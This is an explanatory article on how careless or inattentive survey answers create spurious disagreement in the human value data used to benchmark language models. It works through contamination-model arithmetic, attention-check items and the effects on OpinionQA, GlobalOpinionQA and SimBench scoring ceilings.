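# Careless survey answers and spurious disagreement in human value data

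## Human value references and careless answers

Careless answers are survey answers that people give without paying enough attention to the question. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied them for decades. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because researchers often judge a language model by how closely its answers to moral and political questions match the percentages of people who chose each option. Careless answers count as much as considered ones in those percentages, so some of the disagreement that a model must reproduce to score well may not be about values.

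In a December 2023 online poll of Americans, for example, 48% of respondents under 30 said abortion should never be legal, or should be legal only in special circumstances such as a danger to the mother's life. The poll used an opt-in sample, made up of people who volunteer for online surveys, often for a small reward. The following month the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked the same question, worded identically, of a probability sample, made up of people drawn at random from a list covering the population (in this case home addresses). Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 23% of the under-30s in that sample gave the restrictive answers.

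The two polls' totals do not show how much of that 25-point gap is about values. The wording was identical, and young Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds on that scale in a month. Chance is too small an explanation, since even if each poll had reached only 200 people under 30, it would seldom produce a gap of more than about 9 points. Either the polls reached people with different views, or many of the opt-in answers were not sincere. Pew favors the second explanation and points to "bogus respondents" who rush through surveys for the reward and may claim to be young to get past screening questions. But Pew inferred this from earlier studies of opt-in polls and did not identify the insincere respondents in the December one. Random clicking alone can hardly explain the gap. If random clicks fall evenly on the permissive and restrictive sides, more than nine in ten of the supposed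 under-30s would have had to click at random to turn 23% into 48%. Some of the gap must therefore come from careless clicks that lean one way, older people posing as young, or a real difference between volunteers and everyone else.

### Where the human answers come from

A human value reference is the set of human answers to value questions that researchers compare a model's answers with. Either abortion poll could serve as one. A model that gave the restrictive answers 23% of the time would match the Pew data but differ from the opt-in data by 25 points.

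National surveys are the most common source of human value data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which tests how well models simulate survey respondents, takes its human answers from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Other researchers have turned polls into test sets, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two of these, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, as widely used. A second source is moral questionnaires, which are sets of statements that psychologists wrote to measure what a person considers right and wrong. The third is paid annotation, in which people label or rate text, including text written by models. For instance, they may mark a reply as toxic or choose the better of two replies.

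A reference also needs a stated population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish whole populations, countries and subgroups, and show why the choice matters with an invented example. One group chooses option A 80% of the time, an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time, and a model swaps the two figures. The model's overall share for A is still 50%, which matches the population exactly, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 points.

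### Scoring a model against a spread

Much machine-learning data has one correct label per item. When annotators disagree, researchers commonly keep the majority's label, discard the rest, and mark the model's answer right or wrong. To score a model against a distribution of human answers instead, researchers obtain a share for each option from the model, either by collecting many single answers or by asking it to estimate the whole distribution. They then measure how far those shares are from the human ones.

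Wu and Bodhwani use the example of a question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. A model that always answers "expand broadly" is right every time when scored against the majority answer, but it does badly when scored against the full distribution. One common measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Here the differences are 50, 30 and 20 points, so the distance is 0.5.

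The aim behind this kind of scoring is distributional pluralism: a model should give each answer as often as a stated human population does. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y an answer, g the population, and P_M and P_H are the shares for the model and for the humans. They add that P_H is itself an estimate from observed answers, so the target is uncertain.

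*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) set out this aim, distributional pluralism, alongside two others. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers; on the streets question it would lay out all three positions, however many people held each. Under steerable pluralism, a model follows a stated perspective, for example by answering as a person who puts access for people with limited mobility first. Careless answers probably do least harm to the Overton aim, since a few stray clicks do not make a position reasonable. They harm steerable pluralism when a model's version of a perspective is tested against a group's survey answers. Under distributional pluralism, every careless answer can change the distribution the model is meant to match. The damage is easiest to see where people agree. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a concentrated distribution is the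 right output for such a population. A model that produces one will lose points if careless clicks have spread out the human data.

### What counts as careless

Careless responding, also called insufficient effort responding, means answering a question without paying enough attention to its content. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, include people who ignore the instructions, people who do not read the questions, and people who read them but give the reply no thought. Careless responding need not be deliberate, and it does not include faking. Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021), in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, illustrate the difference with someone who feigns symptoms to get early retirement. That person gives false answers but has read every question carefully.

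Carelessness takes several forms, and they distort the data in different ways.

- **Random responding** scatters answers over the options without regard to content. Schroeders and colleagues dislike the term, because people cannot produce truly random sequences and many careless respondents follow a pattern. As an approximation it is still useful: random answers flatten a distribution. On a rating scale they also pull the average toward the middle, so if most workers like their jobs, careless answers make job satisfaction look lower than it is.
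- **Straight-lining** means choosing the same option for every question in a block. It is not always careless, since a person may really support all six proposals on a page. Gallup, the polling company, adds that it may reflect a poor questionnaire more than a poor respondent.
- **Patterned responding** runs through the options in order (1-2-3-4-5 and round again) or alternates between two of them. A check for long runs of one answer misses it.
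- **Habitual "yes"**, or acquiescence, is the tendency to answer positively when one has no opinion or finds the question confusing. It piles answers up at one end of the scale.

The last of these overlaps only partly with carelessness, because a confused person may have tried to understand the question. The two are also easy to mix up. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes a survey experiment in which respondents with postgraduate degrees seemed most prone to saying yes. A repeat on the same survey platform gave nearly the same result. The effect disappeared in a larger, better panel, and the researchers concluded that inattentive and fraudulent answers had produced it.

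The same person can answer some questions carefully and others carelessly. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) examined the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. One block of questions asks respondents whether they support always allowing abortion as a matter of choice and whether they support making it illegal in all circumstances. Even after the survey firm had removed people who answered too fast or straight-lined too much, 5% of the remaining respondents in 2020 and 6% in 2022 supported both. A similar pair of questions in another block asked about having more police and having fewer, and only about 2% of the sample contradicted themselves on both topics. Many of the people who contradicted themselves on one block were evidently paying attention on the other, so Blatte and Schaffner treat attention as a matter of degree.

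### Other reasons why answers differ

Carelessness is one of five sources of spread that a dataset of moral answers can contain. Pluralism is meant to preserve only one of the five, real disagreement, in which attentive people understand the question in the same way and hold different views. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call this disagreement signal, and call variation from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes noise. They argue that subjective tasks contain noise too, so the claim that no opinion is wrong does not justify keeping every label. That seems right, but noise is harder to identify in moral answers. An annotator who differs from the others on how often a name appears in a document has probably made a mistake, whereas one who differs on a moral question may have been careless or may hold a different view, and the answer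 alone does not show which.

Ambiguous wording produces varied answers even among attentive respondents, because they are in effect answering different questions. Ryan Kennedy, a researcher at an Ohio State University democracy institute, asked Americans whether it is ever justified for citizens to use violence for political goals. He writes in TribLive, a news outlet, that almost 15% said it sometimes could be, but many had the American Revolution or the French Resistance in mind. Only about 3% of respondents were thinking of the United States today.

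Vague wording and carelessness can inflate the same figure, and Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) tried to separate their effects in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*. They described one specific attack, in which a driver hit a group of political opponents, and then asked which state it had happened in to identify inattentive respondents. Of those who could not name the state, 38% called the attack justified, compared with 12% of those who could. But 80% of the inattentive group also said the driver should face criminal charges, fairly close to the 93% of the attentive group, so they were not answering every question blindly. A failed check makes it more likely that a given answer is careless but does not prove it.

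People also change their minds honestly, or waver between two answers that both seem right to them. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that about 25% of respondents answer differently when asked the same question twice, even if nothing relevant has happened in between. Wavering, carelessness and other causes all contribute to that figure, and a single survey cannot separate them because it records only one answer per person.

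Finally, sampling error is the chance difference between a sample and the population it is drawn from. With 100 respondents and a true share of 50%, the observed share will often fall between 40% and 60%. This is a serious problem for small subgroups, and it is why *When Synthetic Users Fail* draws only about 100 respondents per question for the models to imitate but estimates the human distribution from the full survey. Adding respondents reduces sampling error but not the rate of careless answers. If one answer in ten is careless, a sample of a million has 100,000 careless answers.

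### Two questions that catch inattention

Since an unusual moral answer may be sincere, psychologists include questions that they think every attentive person will answer the same way. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) has two of these among its 32 items. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). One consideration, listed between an item about purity and decency and another about care for the vulnerable, is "Whether or not someone was good at math." In the second half, respondents rate their agreement with statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement is "It is better to do good than to do bad." Neither item counts toward the score. Someone who rates math ability "very relevant" to right and wrong, or who disagrees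 that doing good is better than doing bad, probably hasn't read the item.

Researchers differ on what to do with such people. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* excluded only the 11 people who failed both items, which left 301. Respondents failed the math item if they rated it "somewhat relevant" or higher, and failed the other if they disagreed with it at all. This rule is lenient. Someone who picks among the six options at random fails each item half the time and both a quarter of the time, so three in four random clickers stay in. Someone who gives the same number throughout always stays in, because numbers in the upper half of the scale fail only the math item and those in the lower half fail only the other.

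A strict rule can also exclude people who answered sincerely. Mobayed and Sanders (2022), in *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, gave the questionnaire to 1,076 British participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They report 159 failures on the math item, 18 on the "do good" item, and eight people who failed both. Random clicking would not produce this imbalance. Even if every rating above 0 counts as failing the math item, random clickers would fail it only five times for every three failures on the "do good" item. Habitual agreement or sincere belief could produce the imbalance. Two flagged participants objected, and Mobayed and Sanders came to think they had a point, because a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might believe that working out those results takes some arithmetic. They therefore removed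 people who had failed only the math item just when they had also finished the questionnaire in under four minutes, a total of 29 people.

About 15% of that sample failed the math item. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* excluded 77 of 2,212 visitors to Project Implicit, a psychology research website, or 3.5%, for high ratings on the questionnaire's catch item. Estimates of careless responding in general range from 3.5% to 46% in the studies that Schroeders and colleagues list, depending on the sample and the method, so any calculation of its effects has to cover a range of rates.

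## How careless answers change the spread of answers to one question

Every answer in a dataset is either attentive or careless, so the share of answers that each option receives is a weighted average of two shares:

r = (1 − ε)p + εq.

Here p is the sincere distribution, the shares of each option among people who answered attentively, and q is the careless distribution, the shares among careless answers. The contamination rate ε is the fraction of answers that are careless, and r is the observed distribution, the only one of these four quantities that the dataset shows. Statisticians call this Huber's contamination model, and *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (Kim, 2026) applies it to questionnaires. The formula's one simplification is to treat every answer as either attentive or careless, although attention comes in degrees. The main assumptions are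 in the values someone chooses for ε and q.

The estimate of ε depends heavily on those assumptions. In the abortion polls, if careless answers were split evenly (q = 0.5), more than nine in ten answers would have to be careless to raise Pew's 23% to the opt-in poll's 48%. If every careless answer was restrictive instead (q = 1), the formula becomes 0.48 = (1 − ε) × 0.23 + ε, and ε is only 32%.

Subtracting p from both sides gives r − p = ε(q − p). Each share moves a fraction ε of the way from its sincere value toward its careless value, so no share can move by more than ε.

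### One careless answer in ten on a consensus item

The effect is largest on a consensus item, a question that nearly all attentive people answer the same way. Suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "It is fine to hurt animals for fun" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). 900 people answer attentively, with p = (0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01). The other 100 click at random, which gives ε = 0.10 and a uniform q of 0.20 per option.

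| Answer | Attentive | Careless | Total | Careless part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 20 | 830 | 2% |
| 2 | 54 | 20 | 74 | 27% |
| 3 | 18 | 20 | 38 | 53% |
| 4 | 9 | 20 | 29 | 69% |
| 5 | 9 | 20 | 29 | 69% |

The observed distribution is r = (0.83, 0.074, 0.038, 0.029, 0.029). The majority share has dropped from 90% to 83%, so the share giving any other answer has grown from 10% to 17%. Nearly half of the 170 people who gave another answer weren't reading. Their answers are spurious disagreement, which is spread caused by careless answers rather than differing views.

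The mean moves in the same way as the shares. If μ is the mean of the sincere answers and ν the mean of the careless ones, the observed mean is (1 − ε)μ + εν, which here rises from 1.17 to 1.35. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, needs a little more work. Write σ² for the variance of p and τ² for the variance of q. A variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The average of the squares is (1 − ε)(σ² + μ²) + ε(τ² + ν²), and subtracting the square of the observed mean leaves

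(1 − ε)σ² + ετ² + ε(1 − ε)(μ − ν)².

In the example, the three terms are 0.325, 0.200 and 0.301, which add up to a variance of 0.83. Without the careless answers, which are one in ten, the variance would be 0.36, less than half as much. The 0.325 comes from differences among the attentive answers, and the 0.200 from differences among the careless ones. The 0.301 comes from the distance between the two groups' averages, 1.17 and 3, and would be there even if all the careless people had chosen the same option.

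Variance treats the options as evenly spaced points on a line, while entropy ignores their order and measures only how evenly the answers are spread over them. Entropy is the sum of −r log₂ r over the options. It ranges from 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer to 2.32 bits when five options are equally popular. In the example it rises from 0.63 to 0.98 bits.

Another way to express consensus is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, which is the sum of the squared shares. It falls from 0.81 to 0.70. To see why, consider the possible pairs. In 81% of them both answers are attentive, and these match as often as before. In the other 19% at least one answer is a random click, which matches anything one time in five. With m options and uniform q, this gives

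Σr² − 1/m = (1 − ε)²(Σp² − 1/m).

Agreement above the chance level of 1/m is therefore multiplied by the square of the attentive fraction, so 10% carelessness removes 19% of it. *CUB models* (Di Nardo and Simone, 2016) gives an equivalent formula using the Gini index, a rescaled version of the chance that two answers differ.

At 3.5% carelessness, the low end of the range that Schroeders and colleagues list, the majority share is 88% and pairwise agreement is 0.77. At the high end, 46%, the share falls to 58% and agreement to 0.38, so an item with almost no real dissent looks controversial. The majority option still comes first, because uniform noise shrinks every option's share by the same factor and then adds the same amount to each. Careless answers that favor one option can change the order.

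### Why the rarest answers are the least trustworthy

For any option, the share of answers that are careless is εq/r. When q is uniform, εq is the same for every option, so this share is largest where r is smallest. That is why an overall carelessness rate of 10% becomes 69% among the people who chose the rarest option. Even with an overall rate of 3.5%, it would be 42%.

Much lower error rates can distort results if the option is rare enough. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner studied an American election survey that interviewed the same people in 2010 and 2012. About 0.1% of those who said they were citizens in 2010 said they were non-citizens in 2012. The sample had nearly 19,000 citizens, so about 19 of them would be expected to tick the wrong box, and only 105 people in total said in 2012 that they were not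 citizens. Other researchers had used this survey to estimate how often non-citizens vote. Among the 85 people who said both times that they were not citizens, Ansolabehere and colleagues found no valid votes in 2010.

In *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) repeated a US government survey in which 4% of respondents had reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach. They found that every report of swallowing household cleaners came from someone their quality checks had flagged as problematic. Whether someone swallowed a cleaner is a question of fact, which makes the errors easier to spot. The same arithmetic applies to a moral question, where a handful of answers endorsing cruelty may come from a real minority or may be mostly stray clicks.

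Researchers can make the problem worse when they group the options. Westwood and colleagues discuss a question on whether it is justified for one's own party to use violence, with five answers running from "not at all" to "a great deal". Earlier researchers had counted the top four as support, so a random click counts as support 80% of the time. In one of Westwood and colleagues' experiments, 31% of respondents failed a comprehension check. If that share clicked at random and nobody supported violence, the survey would show 0.31 × 0.8 = 24.8% support. They call this example extreme, and it is, because they also found that many people who failed the check still gave sensible answers elsewhere. On a balanced scale where only two of the five options count as support, the same clicking would produce 12.4%. If more than 80% of people really supported violence, random clicks on the original scale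 would make support look lower than it is.

### When careless answers hide disagreement

Random clicks do not always increase the variance. Comparing the variance formula with σ² shows that the observed variance exceeds the sincere one exactly when

τ² + (1 − ε)(μ − ν)² > σ².

On the consensus item, the left side is 5.0 and the right side is 0.36. A polarized item with p = (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4) has a sincere mean of 3, the same as the mean of random clicks, so the distance term is zero. The sincere answers have a variance of 3.40, and random clicks on five options have a variance of 2. Ten percent carelessness lowers the total variance to 3.26 because some random clicks land in the middle of the scale, which no attentive respondent chose.

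On the same item, entropy rises from 1.72 to 1.87 bits even though variance falls, and pairwise agreement falls from 0.34 to 0.31. Careless answers therefore make the public look slightly less divided than it is if division is measured by variance, but more divided if it is measured by entropy. When q is uniform, careless answers can never lower entropy, because the entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and no distribution over the options has higher entropy than the uniform one. So it is risky to say that noise "adds disagreement" without naming the measure.

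All of this assumes that careless answers are spread evenly across the scale, but they may well not be. Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015), in *Insufficient effort responding*, observe that inattentive answers as a whole tend to gather around the midpoint of a rating scale, while Litman and colleagues cite evidence that careless people in online panels lean toward "yes". The next table shows how 10% carelessness affects the consensus item under different assumptions about where careless answers fall.

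| Careless answers | Majority share | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Spread evenly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| All on the midpoint | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| All on the far end | 0.81 | 1.65 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| All on the majority option | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

When careless answers all land on the majority option, every measure in the table makes the consensus look stronger than it is. This can easily happen when the popular option comes first in the list, because people who always click the first option then join the majority. Habitual yes-saying has the same effect when the consensus answer is "yes". If the wording is reversed so that attentive people disagree, the same yes-sayers land at the opposite end of the scale from the majority and raise the variance from 0.36 to 1.65. Two items that measure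 the same moral view could therefore show very different amounts of disagreement only because one is worded positively and the other negatively.

The careless people in the midpoint row all give the same answer, yet they reduce agreement slightly more than random clickers do, because they never choose the majority option, which random clickers sometimes choose by luck.

### Straight-liners look random on a single question

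If each straight-liner picks an option at random, then on any one question a fifth of them choose each of the five options. People who pick a new option at random for every question produce the same q, and therefore the same r, so analyzing a single question cannot distinguish the two groups.

A second question distinguishes random clickers, who repeat their previous answer one time in five, from straight-liners, who always repeat it. This difference affects correlations between questions and what researchers can infer about q. Kim reanalyzed personality questionnaires from 394 online participants and found that those who failed attention checks had scores concentrated around the midpoint of each scale. Each score adds up eight to ten answers, so random clicking would also produce scores near the midpoint, and the finding doesn't show that careless people click the middle option. The average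 of ten random clicks on a five-point scale falls between about 2.1 and 3.9 in 19 cases out of 20, even though each click is equally likely to be a 1 or a 5.

Straight-lining can produce the same clustering if some statements are worded in reverse and researchers flip their scores. With four reversed statements out of ten, answering 1 throughout gives an average of 2.6, and answering 5 throughout gives 3.4. Scale scores that cluster in the middle are therefore weak evidence of where careless answers fall on a single moral question.

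### Recovering the sincere answers

If ε and q are known, the mixture formula can be turned around:

p = (r − εq)/(1 − ε).

In the consensus example, the correction subtracts 0.02 from each observed share and divides by 0.9, which gives exactly (0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01). With real data, the result would be exact except for sampling error.

Physicists use the same subtraction. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) describes a detector that records gamma rays from a radioactive source mixed with background radiation. Once physicists know what fraction of the rays came from the source, they can subtract the source's energy pattern and recover the background. They can measure the source on its own in a laboratory, but survey researchers have no pure sample of careless answers. The closest they have is the answers from people who failed an attention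 check, and some of those people answered the moral question properly.

Suppose that q is known but ε is not. The data then set a limit on ε, because no sincere share can be negative. The careless answers to an option, εq, can't outnumber all the answers to it, so

ε ≤ the smallest value of r/q over the options.

For the consensus item this is 0.029/0.20, or 14.5%. Zhu and colleagues restate a 2010 proof by Blanchard and colleagues that this is the largest rate compatible with the data. They also show that this limit exceeds the true rate by (1 − ε) times the smallest value of p/q, so here it is 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.05. The limit equals the true rate only if careless people choose some option that attentive people never do. No attentive person chose the midpoint of the polarized item, so the limit there is 0.02/0.20, which is the true rate of 10%.

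The catch items in moral questionnaires rely on the same idea and have the same weakness. The calculation counts attentive people as careless if they choose the supposedly impossible answer, as a consequentialist might on the math item.

The limit is also unreliable in small samples, because it depends on the rarest option. With 100 respondents, each of the two rarest options on the consensus item would get about three answers, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one of them would get none. The calculated limit would then be zero, even though about ten of the answers were careless.

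### Why one question cannot reveal the contamination rate

A limit of 14.5% leaves a wide range. Every row in the following table produces the same observed shares when mixed with uniform clicks at the stated rate.

| Assumed ε | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.074 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 5% | 0.863 | 0.067 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
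| 10% | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 14.5% | 0.937 | 0.053 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A larger sample would estimate r more precisely but would not show which row is correct. Zhu and colleagues make the general argument that, for any split of the data into sincere and careless answers, moving some of the careless ones into the sincere group leaves the total unchanged. For example, twenty answers spread evenly over five options could come from twenty inattentive people or from twenty people with five different opinions.

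If q is also unknown, the 14.5% limit disappears. The observed shares would fit a population in which all attentive people strongly disagree with the statement and 17% of answers are careless and avoid that option, but they would also fit one with no careless answers. Horowitz and Manski (1992) prove more generally, in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, that researchers who know only an upper limit on the error rate can never reject the possibility that the data are free of errors.

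One way around this is to make an assumption about p. Di Nardo and Simone fit rating data with a mixture of a uniform distribution and a shifted binomial, which has a single peak and falls away in a fixed pattern. Because that pattern is fixed, the data determine the weight of the uniform part. In ratings of a student advice service at the University of Naples, this weight was 13% for overall satisfaction and 32% for the opening hours. Di Nardo and Simone call the uniform part uncertainty rather than carelessness, and include in it laziness, ignorance of the subject and trouble understanding the question. *A Model-Based Fuzzy Analysis of Questionnaires* (2019) adds that the uniform shape is itself a choice, and that replacing it changes what the weight means.

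This approach is especially unreliable on consensus items. The sincere answers in the worked example have a longer tail than a shifted binomial allows. Even if fitted to those answers alone, the model would assign about 6% of them to the uniform part. It would misclassify a few sincere dissenters as noise, which a pluralist would want to avoid.

Kim is more flexible about q but also needs a model of p. For any proposed p, there is a smallest contamination rate that could reconcile it with the data. If p is the true sincere distribution for the consensus item, that rate is 7.8%, which would mean that careless people never chose option 1. When little is known about q, Kim's method favors versions of p that need less contamination. Another version of the method assumes that careless scores fall on only a few values. In simulations, it estimated the attentive average well when careless people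 straight-lined, but less well when they clicked at random, because random scores overlap with sincere ones. On the personality data, where about a third of participants had failed at least one check, it estimated contamination rates of 8% to 28%, depending on the scale. Kim warns that these figures measure departures from the assumed curve rather than all careless responding.

### Bringing in information from outside the question

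Researchers can use an attention check to estimate the share of inattentive respondents, ε, if they allow for lucky guesses. Tyler (2025), in *Bounding causal effects in survey experiments with noncompliance or inattention*, assumes that attentive people always pass and that inattentive people pass at a known rate α. The failure rate is therefore ε(1 − α). If inattentive people pick at random from five options with one correct answer, α is 20%, so an 8% failure rate means that 10% of respondents were inattentive.

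The result depends on α, which is a guess. If the correct answer to the check is one that careless people tend to pick, such as "yes", α might be one half, and the same 8% failure rate would mean that 16% were inattentive. Tyler therefore recommends trying a range of values. The method also estimates only how many people were inattentive to the check. That number may differ for the question of interest, because people can be careless on one block of a survey and careful on another, as the abortion and policing questions showed.

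Horowitz and Manski calculate a range for the sincere share instead of guessing q. If at most a fraction λ of the answers are careless, the sincere share of any option lies between (r − λ)/(1 − λ) and r/(1 − λ), cut off at 0 and 1. If λ is 10% for the consensus item, the sincere majority share is between 81% and 92%. The sincere share of the rarest option is between 0 and 3.2%, so the data cannot establish that anyone sincerely holds that view. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024), in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, develop a related method that allows for errors in attention checks. Grimmer presented an earlier version in 2023, using extreme anti-democratic attitudes as the example. The headline figures were alarming, but the data were consistent with effectively no one holding those attitudes.

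These ranges describe the people who answered attentively. A human value reference is usually presented as describing a whole population, which includes careless respondents, who have moral views even if they didn't report them. If they would have answered like everyone else, p describes them as well. If their views could differ in any way, Horowitz and Manski's range widens to run from r − λ to r + λ, which is 73% to 93% for the majority option. Deleting careless respondents does not solve this. Tyler and colleagues point out that it changes who is in the sample. If inattentive people are younger than the rest, for example, the remaining answers will describe an older population than the survey was meant to measure.

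## How careless answers change agreement ceilings and alignment scores

A benchmark's agreement ceiling is the score of a model that gives each answer exactly as often as attentive people do. Another model can score higher, but only by departing from those frequencies. How much careless answers lower the ceiling depends on the scoring method and the question.

### Ceilings for distance scores

Careless answers move each share a fraction ε of the way toward its careless value, so the total variation distance between p and the observed distribution r is ε times the distance between p and q. On the consensus item about hurting animals for fun, the distance between p and an even spread of clicks is 0.70. If 10% of answers are careless and spread evenly, a model that matches p perfectly scores 0.07 instead of 0.

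Total variation ignores the order of the options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which introduced OpinionQA, explains why this is a problem for opinion scales. If every person answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" and a model that always answers "Not at all" get the same total variation distance. The paper therefore uses the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. To calculate W, one compares the share of people at or below each point of the scale in the two distributions and adds up the gaps. Between p and random clicks the gaps are 0.70, 0.56, 0.38 and 0.19, a total of 1.83. The Wasserstein distance between p and r is also proportional to ε, so at 10% carelessness it is 0.183.

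The OpinionQA score for a question with N options is

1 − W/(N − 1).

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. On the consensus item, the ceiling is 1 − 0.183/4, or about 0.954. On the polarized item, where 40% of attentive people choose each end of the scale, the same rate of random clicking lowers the ceiling only to 0.985. A benchmark's average ceiling therefore depends on its mix of questions as well as how many respondents were careless.

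The perfect model's score also depends on where the careless answers fall. The table shows its score on the consensus item at 10% carelessness. The last column gives the similarity score from *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), which introduced GlobalOpinionQA.

| Careless answers | Total variation distance | OpinionQA score | GlobalOpinionQA similarity |
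|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.070 | 0.954 | 0.897 |
| All on the midpoint | 0.098 | 0.953 | 0.828 |
| All on the far end | 0.099 | 0.904 | 0.809 |
| All on the majority option | 0.010 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The GlobalOpinionQA score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which takes two steps to define. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution a from a distribution b is KL(a‖b) = Σ a log(a/b), summed over the options. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both p and r with the distribution h halfway between them:

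JS(p, r) = ½ KL(p‖h) + ½ KL(r‖h).

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence is much smaller than total variation at low rates of carelessness but grows proportionally faster. At 1% random clicking on the consensus item, total variation is 0.007 and the divergence is 0.0002 bits. At 10% they are 0.07 and 0.011 bits, and at 20% they are 0.14 and 0.032 bits. Doubling the rate from 10% to 20% therefore doubles total variation and roughly triples the divergence. At very small rates, the divergence grows in proportion to ε², or to ε if careless people choose an option that no attentive person chooses.

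Taking the square root means that even a small rate of carelessness lowers the ceiling noticeably. If attentive people are unanimous and 1% of answers are random clicks, the GlobalOpinionQA ceiling falls to 0.94, while the OpinionQA ceiling is 0.995. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state whether they report the divergence or the distance, and which base of logarithm they use. On the consensus item, natural logarithms would give a ceiling of 0.914 instead of 0.897 from the same data.

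One benchmark has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the question at all, provided that careless answers are spread evenly. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers and measured how much closer a model comes to them than a uniform guess u, which gives every option the same share. If a stands for the model's distribution, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(r, a)/TV(r, u)).

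For the perfect model, the numerator is ε × TV(p, u). Random clicks also pull r toward the uniform guess, so the denominator is (1 − ε) × TV(p, u). TV(p, u) cancels, which leaves a ceiling of 100 × (1 − ε/(1 − ε)), or 88.9 at 10% carelessness. Hu and colleagues divide by the denominator averaged over a whole dataset, but the average ceiling is the same if ε is the same for every question.

The best of the 45 models tested scored 40.8. Random clicking would have to reach 37% to bring the ceiling that low, so it probably explains only a small part of the shortfall from a perfect score. It could matter more for differences between models, which can be much smaller than that shortfall.

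### When the worse model wins

Suppose model A answers the consensus item with exactly p, while model B exaggerates the dissent and answers (0.80, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03). Their total variation distances are as follows.

| | From the observed answers r | From the sincere answers p |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.07 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The benchmark ranks B first, although A matches the sincere answers exactly. If the sincere answers stay fixed and the rate of random clicking, ε, rises from zero, A's distance from the data is 0.7ε and B's is 0.1 − 0.7ε, so B moves ahead of A once ε passes 7.1%. Under the Wasserstein distance, this happens at 6.8%, so the choice between these two scores hardly matters here.

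An evaluator knows r but not p, so they must work backward from r to p. They assume a careless distribution q and a rate ε, subtract the careless answers from r as before to recover p, and score both models again. They then raise ε from zero until the ranking changes. In this example, A overtakes B when ε reaches 3.1%.

The 3.1% figure is lower than 7.1% because the two calculations start from different majority shares. The two models tie when the majority share in the reference is 0.85, halfway between their own figures of 0.90 and 0.80. Lowering a sincere share of 0.90 to 0.85 takes 7.1% careless answers, but correcting the observed 0.83 up to 0.85 means assuming only 3.1%. The second figure is the useful one in practice, because it is the rate of carelessness above which the ranking would be wrong. This flip point is below even the lowest rate that Schroeders and colleagues list, 3.5%,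 so B's win should not be trusted without good evidence that these respondents were unusually careful. If the flip point were 30%, most evaluators could keep the ranking.

An equivalent method leaves the human data unchanged. The evaluator mixes the assumed careless answers into each model's distribution, giving (1 − ε)a + εq, and compares the result with r. For total variation and Wasserstein distance, this multiplies every model's distance from p by 1 − ε, so the ranking is the same as if the models were compared with p directly.

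The answer depends on q as well as ε. If all the careless people chose the majority option, correcting for them would lower the majority share, and B would stay ahead at every rate. It therefore makes sense to run the check with several careless distributions, including one that favors "yes" and one that favors the first option. For a benchmark with many questions, the evaluator corrects all of them at once and compares the models' average scores, since a flip on one consensus item may barely affect an average that includes hundreds of contested ones.

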